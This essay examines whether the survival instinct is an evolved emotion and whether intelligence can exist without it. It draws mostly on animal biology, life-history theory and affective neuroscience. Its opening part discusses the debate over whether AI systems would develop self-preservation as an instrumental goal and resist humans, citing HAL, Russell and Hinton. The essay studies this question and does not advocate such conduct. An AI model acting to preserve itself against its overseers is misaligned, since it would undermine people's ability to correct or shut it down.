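# Is the survival instinct an evolved emotion, and can intelligence exist without it?

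## The claim and the terms it uses

"Survival instinct" is the everyday name for whatever moves an animal to keep itself alive, whether by running from a predator, fighting it off, looking for food or hiding. According to one view, this instinct is an emotion that evolved in animals, and intelligence alone would never produce it. This view has drawn attention mainly through the debate about artificial intelligence (AI).

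The way mice respond to an apparent attack from the air is an example of the behaviour to be explained. In *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, Vale, Evans and Branco (2017) put mice in a round arena with 20 holes, only one of which led to a shelter. After letting the mice explore for seven minutes, they projected a dark, expanding spot overhead, roughly what a mouse sees when a hawk dives. The mice set off for the shelter after about 0.2 seconds, in nearly a straight line, even when they had to run towards the spot to get there. When the shelter was closed, they mostly froze instead. A threatening sound that always made them run when they were in the open had almost no effect when they were in the shelter.

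Part of this behaviour needs no learning. *Catch me if you can*, a study of dodging in free-living mice, reports that laboratory mice flee from such a disc although they have never met a bird of prey. The rest depends on knowing where the shelter is, which mice learn quickly. In the experiment by Vale and his colleagues, a single visit to the shelter was enough, and the shortest visit lasted 18 seconds. The mouse may run because it is afraid. It may feel nothing, and run because some mechanism combines the sight of the disc with the memory of the shelter. It may even understand, in some dim way, that a bird of prey would kill it. We cannot tell which of these explanations is right from the experimenters' measurements of running, freezing and head turns.

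### The argument

The best-known recent version of the claim comes from *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), a short article in Scientific American by Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was then also chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They wrote it against the fear that intelligent machines would seize power in order to protect themselves, as the computer HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. With one premise about emotion that the article lacks, the claim runs as follows:

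1. Natural selection gave animals a survival drive.
2. That drive is an affect, a state such as fear or hunger, and not a conclusion that the animal reaches by reasoning.
3. Intelligence is a means to goals and supplies none of its own.
4. So an intelligence that did not evolve need not have the drive.

Everything here except the second premise stays close to what LeCun and Zador wrote. They describe survival and reproduction as goals that are "hardwired as instincts" in even the simplest organisms. They see intelligence as an adaptation that helps an animal reach those goals, as claws, wings or horns do, and none of these creates a wish to dominate. They argue that since AI systems never went through natural selection, intelligence in them can serve whatever goals people set. An essay called *The Selfish Machine* puts the premise about intelligence more starkly, saying that two equally smart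 beings could have entirely different aims, or could have no aims and do nothing. A philosophical paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*, points out that on the optimists' view, intelligent creatures from a distant galaxy might well threaten humanity because they would have evolved, but machines we build would not pose that threat.

The words "need not" are important. The article's subtitle makes the bolder claim that AI never needed to evolve and "so it didn’t develop" a survival instinct. That does not follow. The premises remove one known source of the drive, but there might be others, such as an engineer installing it. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, makes a safer, conditional claim. He expects no instinct for self-preservation in AI systems unless people let them evolve through blind natural selection. LeCun remains confident, as the title of Forlini's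 *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) shows.

The article's evidence also falls short of the claim about survival. LeCun and Zador support their case with animals that are intelligent but not especially domineering. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans do not seek dominance, although the males of both species sometimes fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence, which may be right. But an orangutan that does not seek dominance still has to find food and avoid falls, so the examples do not show that intelligence can exist without a drive to survive, only that it can exist without a drive to dominate.

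Calling the drive an emotion goes further than LeCun and Zador, who speak of instinct throughout. In the public exchange that followed, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the phrase "emotions of survival" to argue that a robot could have reason to protect itself without them. LeCun took up the phrase in his reply. He had already come close to the idea in a magazine article he quotes in the same exchange, which reports him listing self-preservation alongside hunger among the human drives that robots would lack.

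LeCun's later work links drive and emotion even more closely. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes his design for a machine with a "cost module" that computes the machine's discomfort. One part of the module, which learning cannot change, registers things like damage to the machine, and LeCun places the machine's basic drives there. In the full proposal, which *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes, he suggests that pain and hunger may come from brain structures with a similar role, and fear from structures that anticipate outcomes. He concludes that agents of this type will "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". This is compatible with the conclusion that an unevolved intelligence need not have a survival drive, because engineers would put the drive into this machine.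 It fits badly with any version of the claim that says such a drive can only come from evolution.

The premise about affect still matters to the argument. If a mouse fled because it had worked out that death would be bad for it, any creature able to reason as well as the mouse might reach the same conclusion, whether or not it had evolved. If fear or hunger moves the mouse instead, a reasoner without such states has no obvious reason to act as the mouse does. But this premise is about animals, and another kind of mind might come to protect itself in a different way.

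### The terms

*Survival behaviour* is anything an organism does that tends to keep it alive, whether or not it feels anything. A fly freezing near a threat is an example. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux extends the term to single cells in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022). Bacteria approach useful substances and tumble away from harmful ones, and in his view neither hunger nor fear is involved.

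A *survival drive* is an inner state that moves a creature to keep itself alive. Hunger in mice is an example. AgRP neurons in the mouse's hypothalamus become active when the body runs short of energy. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) found that stimulating these neurons briefly, before any food was available, led to intense and persistent food-seeking and eating. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* cites earlier work showing that even mice that have eaten their fill will eat voraciously if an experimenter activates these neurons. The drive can therefore be active when the body doesn't need food.

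An *affect* is a state that is good or bad for the creature in it and pushes it to act, like the pain that keeps a dog off its injured leg. Some authors use the word more narrowly. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* cites a definition in which affect is how a person feels at a given moment, ranging from pleasant to unpleasant and from low energy to high. This narrower usage assumes consciousness, which would prejudge the question for most animals.

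An *emotion* is an affect directed at something, such as fear of a predator. *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* (Kret, Massen and de Waal, 2022) describes an experiment in which rhesus macaques saw a person in a lab coat holding a catching net. The skin on the monkeys' noses cooled, and they often bared their teeth or smacked their lips. Kret and her colleagues regard this response as a negative emotion and hold that emotions can exist without awareness. LeDoux reserves words like "fear" for the conscious experience, a position that *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* treats as extreme.

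A *feeling* is the conscious experience of an affect. In another example from Kret and colleagues, a chimpanzee stares at a snake, utters soft alarm calls and moves slowly out of the way. The feeling, if there is one, is what it is like for the chimpanzee to be scared. Kret and colleagues define feelings slightly differently, as mental representations of the bodily changes during an emotion.

*Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it to reach goals in many kinds of situation. LeCun and Zador define it more loosely, as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal". Their definition does not require breadth, so learning the way to one hole would be enough for a mouse to qualify. Chimpanzees come nearer to the first definition because they take account of what other chimpanzees believe, even when the belief is false, and such knowledge is useful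 almost anywhere they compete or cooperate.

Biologists explain in two ways why a mouse flees. The *ultimate explanation* is the reason selection favoured the trait. Mice that ran from hawks left more young than mice that stayed where they were. The *proximate explanation* is the mechanism in the individual mouse, which includes its eyes, its brain circuits, its memory of the shelter and its fear, if it has any. *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* reports that mice escaped from an expanding disc overhead in 42 of 56 trials, with a median delay of 0.45 seconds. When the disc appeared on a screen at the side, they escaped in 36 of 68 trials, with a median delay of 1.79 seconds. A long history of attacks from above is a plausible ultimate explanation of the difference, but the experiment did not test it, and it would not identify the brain circuits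 responsible. The claim about the survival instinct combines an ultimate explanation, that selection gave animals the drive, with a proximate one, that the drive is an affect, and each needs its own evidence.

A creature wants a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* as a means to something else. A hungry rat that presses a lever wants the food, and wants the lever down only because food follows. LeCun makes the same distinction between "hardwired objectives" and "instrumental subgoals", and says the subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly. The premise that intelligence supplies no goals can only be about final goals, since finding instrumental ones is a large part of what intelligence does. LeCun and Russell disagree about how much it matters that self-preservation might be one of these instrumental goals.

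### What "inseparable" can mean

Someone who says that the survival drive could not be separated from intelligence may be making a historical, a functional or a conceptual claim.

The historical claim that the survival instinct and intelligence evolved together in living beings is fairly safe. Hyvärinen, in *Suffering due to self-needs*, points out that even the simplest organisms have a survival instinct, in the sense of behaviour triggered by threats to their existence, and that sophisticated intelligence developed later. Every intelligent animal therefore descends from creatures that already protected themselves. He adds that the order is reversed in AI, where engineers program intelligence first and a tendency to self-preservation might or might not follow.

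The functional claim is that a mind cannot work without the survival drive. Some cognitive scientists of the enactive school defend it, tracing perception and reasoning back to an organism's constant work of maintaining itself. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who belongs to this school, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that a system that really cared about anything would care about existing before it cared about its tasks. The same article quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who expects any sufficiently intelligent agent to derive the goal of surviving from its other goals. His position is different because it treats the drive as a product of intelligence, which means a mind could work perfectly well before the drive appeared.

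The conceptual claim is that the concept of intelligence includes the survival drive, so an intelligent being with no wish to live would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. The claim is false under LeCun and Zador's definition, and under any other that refers to goals without specifying one. If we defined intelligence as an organism's skill in pursuing its own survival, the claim would be true, but only because of how we had defined the word.

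The historical claim can be true while the functional and conceptual claims are false. Flight, one of the abilities to which LeCun and Zador compare intelligence, is an example. Birds and bats get hungry, and their ancestors did long before any of them flew, so flight in these animals has never occurred without hunger. But an aeroplane flies without hunger. It needs fuel, but no inner state moves it to look for some. A person can also explain what flying is without mentioning hunger. The example shows only that this combination is possible. Determining whether intelligence is like flight in this respect requires evidence beyond the shared history of drive and intelligence in animals.

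The premises need different kinds of evidence. Whether selection gave animals a drive to survive (premise 1) depends on what selection favours, which may be offspring more than survival as such. Whether the drive is an affect (premise 2) depends on what fear is and on whether it causes flight or only accompanies it. Several questions bear on whether intelligence is only a means (premise 3). Can a person or an animal lose the urge to protect itself and still think well? Does reasoning suffer when feeling is lost? Must a mind have its own survival at stake in order to be a mind? Could a being conclude by reason alone that it should go on living? If it could, intelligence would be a source of final goals and not only a means. The step to the conclusion (4) faces Russell's objection that having any goal may give a mind reason to preserve itself. The behaviour of artificial systems is the closest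 thing to a direct test of this step.

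## What natural selection builds: survival as a means to reproduction

The argument starts from the premise that natural selection gave animals a survival drive, as when mice run from hawks. But selection favors a longer life only if it leads to more descendants. A mutation that doubled a mouse's lifespan but made it sterile would disappear when the first mouse to carry it died, while one that halved the lifespan but doubled the number of young that grew up to breed would most likely spread.

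Buss (1997) concludes from this, in *Human Social Motivation in Evolutionary Perspective*, that self-preservation cannot be the master motive of humans or any other organism. He points to the peacock's tail, which uses energy and attracts predators but evolved because it attracts peahens. He also argues that women outlive men by seven years on average because men take risks for status and mates. That example is less certain, since men and women also differ in smoking, work and physiology.

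### What an adult's life is worth in offspring

Biologists can express the value of survival as a number of offspring. Annual plants flower once and die, while perennials survive to flower again. *Between semelparity and iteroparity* (Hughes, 2017) recounts how the ecologist Lamont Cole calculated that an annual would gain exactly as much by becoming perennial as by adding one individual to its average brood. Producing one more seed takes far fewer resources than surviving a winter, so nearly all organisms should breed once and die, which biologists call semelparity. Yet *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026) found reports of it in only about 5,000 of the million named animal species, or 0.5 per cent.

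Charnov and Schaffer resolved the puzzle in *Life history consequences of natural selection* (1973). Cole had in effect assumed that adults and young were equally likely to survive, but in nature adults usually have a much better chance. Course notes from Brown University set out the corrected comparison in a few lines.

Suppose that one type of female breeds once, at the age of one, and dies. A second type has a smaller brood at that age and another every year that she lives. A newborn of either type has a chance c of surviving its first year, and an adult of the second type has a chance P of surviving from one year to the next. A year after breeding, the first female has left behind, on average,

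c × (one-time brood)

adults ready to breed. The second has left

c × (yearly brood) + P

because she may still be there herself. Breeding once therefore wins when

one-time brood − yearly brood > P/c.

The ratio P/c is the value of an adult's chance of survival, measured in newborns. If P is 0.5 and c is 0.01, an adult with an even chance of surviving to the next year is worth 50 newborns, since only one newborn in a hundred will live that long. A female that breeds once must then produce more than 50 extra offspring to do better than one that breeds repeatedly. If P and c are both 0.5, she needs only one extra offspring to do equally well. The adult's risk of dying is the same in both cases, but her survival is worth fifty times less in the second because more of her young survive. *Life history strategies*, a chapter from an online ecology course, gives an example in which 80 per cent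 of adults and one newborn in a thousand survive. A female that breeds once would then have to produce 800 more offspring.

Most young animals die, so high ratios are common, and where the ratio is high selection favours adults that flee, hide and feed well enough to breed again. This part of the premise holds. But selection does not favour survival in an adult with no chance of breeding again, however healthy she is. Mothers of the wolf spider *Geolycosa domifex* come close to this. According to Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, the mother lays her clutch in a sealed burrow and has to open it to let the hatchlings out, at which point wasps kill more than 99 per cent of mothers. A mother that saved her strength for a second brood would almost always die before producing it.

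The formula assumes that every year is alike. When conditions vary, one bad season for the young can wipe out a line that breeds only once, while long-lived parents can breed again. This gives adult survival extra value that P/c leaves out. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez also review models in which selection can favor breeding only once. If most of the gain from breeding comes with the last bit of effort, as it might in a contest where the runner-up gets nothing, an animal may do best to put all its effort into one attempt, even if it would otherwise have been likely to survive.

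### Animals that die in breeding

*Life History Trade-Offs* (2020) opens with the life cycle of the sockeye salmon, which hatches in an Alaskan stream, spends several years growing in the ocean and then swims back to the same stream to spawn. It dies soon afterwards. According to Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, the direct cause is the fish's own physiology, including a surge of the stress hormone cortisol, rather than exhaustion. By then a male has used up nearly all his fat and a third of his protein. Members of the salmon family that breed once use more than 70 per cent of their energy reserves on reproduction, while those that breed repeatedly use less than 60 per cent.

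No female sockeye holds anything back when she spawns, so biologists can't measure how long she would live if she did. Instead, they compare her with her relatives. Crespi and Teo studied 12 species that migrate from the sea and seven freshwater populations. The freshwater fish, which travel only short distances to spawn, were smaller, laid smaller eggs and bred more than once. The fish that bred once made long, dangerous journeys and had the largest bodies and eggs. A later analysis of 363 populations found a similar result for females. P/c predicts this, since a fish that is unlikely to complete the journey twice has little to gain from surviving the first. These comparisons can't rule out every other difference between the species, but the pattern also appears within single species. Capelin that migrate to the deep ocean to spawn die there, while capelin that spawn on beaches live to breed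 again.

The early deaths of male *Antechinus*, small Australian marsupials, are harder to explain by danger from their surroundings. At 11 months old, the males mate during one short season, copulating for 12 to 14 hours at a time and going without food and sleep. Within three weeks, they all die of internal bleeding and infections caused by their own hormones. Males that never mated die too, and only castrated ones survive. Females share the males' nests and home ranges but can live for two years and breed twice, so the surroundings don't make death inevitable at that age. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez conclude that competition between males drives the deaths. Females mate with several males, and the dominant males, which father the most young, die soonest.

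The male redback spider offers himself as food to the female while mating. *Juvenile Experience with Male Cues Triggers Cryptic Choice Mechanisms* describes three to five hours of courtship on the female's web, followed in a complete mating by two copulations, one for each of her sperm stores. After inserting the first of his two mating organs, the male somersaults onto her fangs. According to *Functional morphology of immature mating in a widow spider*, females attack and eat males only when the males are in this position. A male that the female eats copulates for longer than one she spares, and she is less likely to mate again, so he fathers a larger share of her young. While she feeds, he draws his vital organs towards the front of his body, which lets him keep transferring sperm.

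*Alternative mating tactics in brown widow spiders* reports that when researchers froze pairs of this related species during mating and X-rayed them, they found that the somersault did not help the male's organs reach any deeper. The benefit must come from something else, presumably from feeding the female. In both species, males also mate with females that have not yet had their final moult, but they do not somersault then, so the sacrifice is a response to mating with adult females.

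Biologists disagree about why self-sacrifice helps a male redback reproduce. Maydianne Andrade, whose experiments established much of what they know about redback cannibalism, has suggested that a small male may never find a second mate, which would make P in the formula close to zero. *Does female control and male mating system predict courtship investment* gives this some support, since widow spider males do not eat as adults and many die while searching. Other researchers have replied that self-sacrifice can evolve without low male survival, and that if males so rarely reached a female, they would hardly need such elaborate defences against rivals. Both sides agree that the male's death increases the number of his offspring.

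Leaving descendants is the ultimate explanation of what the salmon does, but the salmon need not want descendants or know that eggs turn into fish. The proximate explanation includes hormones and an urge to swim upstream. These cases therefore don't justify replacing the survival drive with a reproduction drive. For most of its life, a salmon eats and avoids predators. Selection has equipped it to do both, and to stop protecting itself at about the point where further protection would no longer help it leave descendants, as a female octopus stops eating once she has laid her eggs.

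### Hamilton's rule and the honeybee

Salmon and redbacks die for their own offspring, but a honeybee worker that stings a bear dies for a colony in which she will probably never have any. The barbs on her sting catch in mammals' skin, and when she pulls away, the sting tears out of her abdomen along with the venom sac and part of her gut.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how such behaviour can evolve. An animal's relatives carry copies of many of its genes, so a gene can spread by making its bearer help them, even at the bearer's expense. Hamilton's rule states when this will happen:

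relatedness × benefit > cost.

The cost is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and the benefit is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result. Relatedness measures how much more likely the two are to share a gene than two random members of the population. A worker bee's relatedness to her mother, the queen, is one half.

A worker loses little reproduction by dying, because workers seldom lay eggs. If she would otherwise have left 0.01 offspring on average, natural selection favors her fatal sting when it adds more than 0.02 to the number of offspring the queen leaves, after subtracting the effect of losing the worker's future labor. One more sting in a bear's nose could plausibly achieve that. If a solitary bee could expect ten offspring of her own, her death would have to bring her mother more than twenty, which it could hardly ever do. These figures are invented,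 but they show why a suicidal sting makes sense only in an animal that has almost stopped breeding for itself. The queen, whose eggs the colony depends on, has a smoother sting that she can use repeatedly.

Male honeybees also die of torn abdomens, because their mating organ tears off when they mate. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez count the detached organ among the devices by which males obstruct later rivals, but add that queens usually mate with other males anyway. In everyday life, workers and drones both show a survival instinct. Both feed, and a worker will defend herself against another insect. Natural selection favours this self-preservation for the same reason it favours the behaviour that kills them, which is that both help pass on copies of their genes.

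The rule also explains why a parent that risks its life for its young need not be failing at self-protection. It applies to anything that selection shapes, which would include AI systems if people ever let them reproduce and compete.

### Defences that disappear

Animals often lose their defences against predators in places where those predators are absent, whereas one might expect a general attachment to life, if selection had given them one, to persist wherever they live. Such defences have drawbacks. *What Need for Speed?* gives the example of a lizard that retreats into a refuge, where it cannot feed or regulate its temperature properly. In the same study, lizards from islands without certain predators sprinted more slowly than lizards from islands with them.

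Naturalists have noted since Darwin's day that many island animals have little fear of predators, which biologists call island tameness. *How to behave when marooned* lists a comparison of 14 species of the kangaroo family, in which animals on islands were less wary and spent more time feeding than those on the Australian mainland. It also lists a study of chipmunks on an island in Lake Michigan, where camera traps confirmed that there were fewer predators than on the mainland. The island chipmunks were less vigilant than mainland chipmunks, but they still adjusted their vigilance to the cover around them.

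Tameness becomes deadly when predators arrive from elsewhere. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* reports that about 95 per cent of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 happened on islands, and attributes this largely to animals' failure to defend themselves against introduced predators and human hunters.

*From tameness to wariness* describes tests on Menorca of how lizards respond to the scent of snakes. The native lizard, which has died out on the main island but survives on the islets around it, reacted no differently to snake scent than to an odourless sample. The introduced Italian wall lizard slowed down and waved its tail when it smelled one species of snake, but ignored the scent of another, which seems not to hunt lizards there. Its defence is therefore specific to the species of snake. The researchers could not tell whether the native lizard had lost the ability to recognise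 snakes or had never had it.

The rule about islands has exceptions. In *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards*, researchers chased lizards on seven islands and the nearby peninsula. On the islands, 58.2 per cent escaped, compared with 14.4 per cent on the peninsula. The island lizards generally fled earlier and faster. The researchers say that people collecting specimens may have made them wary. If they are right, the exception fits the general account, because wariness would still depend on danger, even though the danger came from an unusual source. It would also suggest that some differences between islands and mainland may come from experience rather than inherited change. Most of these comparisons do not separate the two.

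### One instinct or many defences

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such findings leave room for a general survival instinct. The debate arose over terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. As Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2007) explain it in *On the Compatibility of Terror Management Theory and Perspectives on Human Evolution*, humans, like other animals, are biologically predisposed towards continued life, but only humans are intelligent enough to know that they will die. This knowledge conflicts with the predisposition and could produce overwhelming terror. People control the terror by believing in a culture that gives life meaning and by living up to its standards.

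In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about a different topic, such as watching television or failing an exam. Then they all judge other people. In one study, Christians who had thought about death rated a Christian more favourably and a Jew less favourably, while the control group did not rate them differently. Landau and colleagues count over 300 experiments, and the Ernest Becker Foundation's *Terror Management Theory*, which is sympathetic to the theory, gives a later total of more than 1,500. We can't tell from these totals how many of the results would replicate.

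Buss argues against this theory in his commentary. He says an adaptation has to solve a particular problem of survival or reproduction, and "avoid death" is too vague to be one. Human fears seem to have evolved to handle particular problems. People readily develop fears of snakes, spiders, heights, darkness and strangers, all of which were probably dangerous to their ancestors. Buss also asks why knowing that they will die should terrify people, when it might just as well have made them plan their lives carefully or spend them pursuing pleasure.

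Carlos Navarrete and Daniel Fessler took up the argument in 2005. *Is terror management theory dying?*, a 2006 Cognition and Culture blog post, quotes their best-known example. Alaskan salmon with a survival instinct, they write, would stay in the ocean during the breeding season, safely away from the grizzly bears that line the streams. Salmon may be afraid of predators, "but almost certainly not death". Navarrete and Fessler therefore accept the term "predator-avoidance instinct" but think it makes no sense to speak of a survival instinct.

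Landau and colleagues reply that this conclusion depends on an unusually strict definition. Navarrete and Fessler define an instinct as a mechanism that produces a stereotyped response to a narrow range of stimuli. By that standard, there could be no instinct for language, sociability or aggression either. This is a fair objection to the definition, since few people would deny that humans have an inherited capacity for language just because children don't learn to speak through a single reflex. But it doesn't show that animals have a broad instinct for survival, only that such an instinct is possible.

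The salmon example proves less than Navarrete and Fessler suppose, because a drive can exist and still lose to a stronger one. A father who runs into a burning house for his child still wants to live, and a salmon might have a general wish to live that its urge to spawn overrides every time. The example does show, as Buss claimed, that survival is not the master motive, but it leaves open whether survival is a motive at all.

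Island tameness has a similar weakness as evidence. A lizard that ignores the smell of a snake may lack any general aversion to dying, or it may have one but not know that snakes kill. The second explanation is less plausible because it requires the animal to understand so much. To act on a general wish to stay alive, the lizard would need some idea of death, or at least of its own continued existence, and would have to work out which things threaten it. Specific defences don't require this understanding. The mice that run from a dark disc overhead do not need to know what a hawk would do to them. If an animal already has such defences, as well as hunger and thirst, a general fear of death would add little to its chances of survival.

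Experiments on humans do not settle whether there is a general survival instinct. Navarrete and Fessler think that reminders of death make people rally to their group because allies are useful in danger. If so, other problems that call for allies should have the same effect. *Death Concerns and Other Adaptive Challenges* reports that imagining social isolation made Costa Ricans support their group's ideology more strongly, while thinking about death did not. A second study found the same pattern in Americans. Landau and colleagues argue that the effects are specific to thoughts of one's own death, and cite studies in which thoughts of pain, paralysis or social exclusion failed to produce them. Even if they are right, this would tell us about creatures that know they will die, and would not show that a salmon or a mouse has a general survival instinct.

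"Survival drive" can still serve as a collective name for hunger, thirst, fear of heights and other specific defences, just as "immune system" is a useful name for many cells and molecules that do different jobs. This is consistent with Buss's argument.

A single drive in a stronger sense would be one inner state, or one scale, on which the animal weighs everything that affects its survival. Animals do have to weigh these things. The lizard in its refuge is losing feeding time and must eventually come out, so its hunger and fear cannot be entirely independent. But mating enters into the same decisions. The male *Antechinus* gives up food and sleep to mate, and the male redback gives up his life. Any common scale would therefore have to include more than survival, which can count for very little in these males.

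It seems better, then, to read the first premise as the claim that natural selection gave animals several drives rather than a single survival instinct. These drives tend to keep animals alive in particular circumstances, for as long as this helps them or their relatives to breed. The evidence supports this version well. It also helps the view that an unevolved intelligence need not protect itself, because such a mind would lack a whole set of separate drives, and installing one would not bring the others along, just as hunger does not make an animal afraid of heights.

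But it also casts doubt on the premise that intelligence supplies no goals of its own. Many people do not want to die, whatever the cause, and no list of specific defences includes that wish. If animals never had a general survival instinct, humans cannot have inherited one from them. The wish may have evolved later, in our own ancestors, or people may arrive at it by thinking, once they understand that everything they fear or care about depends on their being alive.

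## Whether the survival drive is an emotion

If natural selection gave animals a set of separate drives, the next premise is that these drives are affects, such as fear and hunger. Bacteria are the hard case for this premise, because *Escherichia coli*, a single cell without a nervous system, swims away from poison. If it can protect itself without an emotion, it is not obvious that a mouse needs one to run from a hawk.

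### How a bacterium avoids poison

*E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. According to *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis*, a cell typically has one to eight of them, turning about 100 times a second. When they all turn counter-clockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a movement called a run. When any of them turns clockwise, it breaks away from the bundle and the cell tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a random direction.

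The cell cannot choose a direction, but it can change how often it tumbles. *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that bacteria are too small to sense a difference in concentration along their own length as they swim. They compare the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago. Biologists call the resulting movement towards or away from a chemical chemotaxis. When *E. coli* swims towards a harmful substance, it works like this:

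1. Molecules of the substance act on receptors in the cell's membrane.
2. The receptors make an enzyme called CheA more active, and CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY.
3. CheY carries the phosphate to the motors of the flagella and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. The cell tumbles and sets off in a new direction.
4. If that direction leads away from the substance, CheA becomes less active and the next tumble comes later. Runs in good directions therefore last longer than runs in bad ones.
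5. CheA also activates a second enzyme, CheB, which removes small chemical tags called methyl groups from the receptors and so returns them to their normal level of activity. Another enzyme, CheR, puts the tags back.

*Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space* describes the pathway from receptor to motor, and *Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* describes how the receptors reset, which biologists call adaptation. Adaptation gives the cell a short memory. The tags on the receptors change more slowly than the receptors respond, so they reflect the concentration a little earlier. In a steady concentration, the cell returns to its usual swimming and responds only when the concentration changes. It can detect changes in receptor occupancy as small as about one part in a thousand, according to *An Agent-Based Model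 of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*.

We now know each step between the poison and the tumble, and none of them requires the cell to dislike the poison. Someone watching through a microscope might still think that it does. LeDoux quotes the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings, who studied single-celled organisms around 1900 and thought that if an amoeba were a large animal, people would at once credit it with pleasure, pain and hunger.

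Ralph Adolphs offers a stricter test in *Viewpoints* (Mobbs 2019), a Nature Neuroscience article in which six neuroscientists answer questions about fear. He distinguishes emotions from reflexes by properties such as persistence, scalability, generalizability and learning. Fear outlasts its cause, comes in degrees, can have many causes and changes with experience. The bacterium's response also comes in degrees, and many chemicals can produce it through the same enzyme. But adaptation cancels the response while the poison is still there, whereas a frightened animal often stays wary after the danger has gone. LeDoux thinks bacteria may be capable of a simple kind of learning, but says nobody has firmly established it.

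There is little reason to call bacterial chemotaxis an emotion, so it shows that survival behaviour can exist without one. A mouse's flight may still involve emotion, because a mouse has neural machinery that a bacterium lacks, and neuroscientists disagree about what that machinery produces.

### Panksepp: felt fear in all mammals

In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, Jaak Panksepp (2011) argued that all mammals have inherited brain systems that produce felt emotions. These systems lie deep in the brain, beneath the neocortex, the outer layer on which human thought depends. He named seven, using capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY.

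His main evidence comes from electrical stimulation. When an experimenter passes a weak current through an electrode in one of these deep regions, the animal behaves as if it were frightened or enraged. Stimulating the FEAR system has similar effects in rats, cats and primates. To test whether the animal cares about the state it is in, the experimenter lets it turn the current on or off, or sees whether it returns to where it received the current. Animals avoid stimulation that produces fearful behaviour and seek out some other kinds. Rats, for instance, make short, very high-pitched chirps when something good happens to them, and they would work to stimulate themselves at every site where stimulation produced these chirps.

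*Panic Disorder* reports that awake patients described terror, a sense of impending death and a desire to flee when surgeons stimulated the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain. *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* (Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues, 2009) describes a 58-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became severely afraid during a test of an electrode near the subthalamic nucleus, another deep brain structure. His heart sped up and he began to sweat, and the same thing happened when the surgeons repeated the test. *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* cites a study of the temporal lobe in which fear made up 84.4 per cent of the emotions that stimulation produced. The fear came mostly from stimulating the amygdala and hippocampus, and seldom from stimulating the neocortex on the side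 of the lobe.

Panksepp reasoned that rewards and punishments feel good or bad to people, and that stimulating the same brain regions rewards or punishes other mammals. He thought the simplest explanation was that these animals feel something too. He argued that anyone who disagrees would have to show that rewards and punishments typically work on people unconsciously.

The weak point is that all these patients had a neocortex, so a current that starts in the midbrain may cause terror only once its effects reach the cortex. Panksepp considered this explanation second best because it adds a step. He also pointed out that the deep regions need the least current, and that stimulating an animal's neocortex does little to reward or punish it. But the feeling might still arise somewhere other than where the process is easiest to start.

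When experimenters removed the neocortex from animals early in life, all seven kinds of emotional behaviour survived, including play. This is good evidence that the behaviour does not depend on the neocortex, but weaker evidence about the feeling, since experimenters can observe only the behaviour. Panksepp also quotes the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who reports that people still feel pain and pleasure after losing the whole insula, a part of the cortex that registers the state of the body. That counts against the proposal that feeling arises in the insula, but not against proposals that it arises elsewhere in the cortex.

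The stimulation itself is also hard to interpret. *Personality neuroscience and psychopathology* notes that a current excites nerve fibres passing through a region as well as the cells there. The same article reports that whether a stimulated animal attacks depends on whether a suitable target is present, which suggests that the current does more than trigger movements. The current seems to put the animal in a state that makes attack likely, and the form of the attack depends on the surroundings.

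If Panksepp was right, the premise about affect is true in its strongest form. On his theory, a mouse runs because of a feeling that it shares with other mammals and that reasoning did not produce. *Affect before diagnosis*, which restated his theory in June 2026, calls such feelings primary and "not derived from cognition". There would also be several of them, as the evolutionary evidence suggests. Besides the seven emotions, Panksepp counted hunger and thirst as a separate kind of affect, concerned with bodily needs. But he thought that the higher functions of the brain might achieve nothing without these older foundations. His theory therefore supports the view that the survival drive is an emotion, but casts doubt on whether intelligence could exist without it.

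### LeDoux: an inherited circuit and a later feeling

Joseph LeDoux began with a simple procedure in which a rat hears a tone and then gets a shock to its feet. The rat soon learns to freeze when it hears the tone. Most scientists call this fear conditioning, though LeDoux now prefers "threat conditioning". He and others traced the pathway through the rat's brain. Signals from the ear reach the lateral nucleus of the amygdala, where the connections between neurons change as the rat learns. From there they pass to the central nucleus, which sends signals that make the rat freeze and prepare its body for danger.

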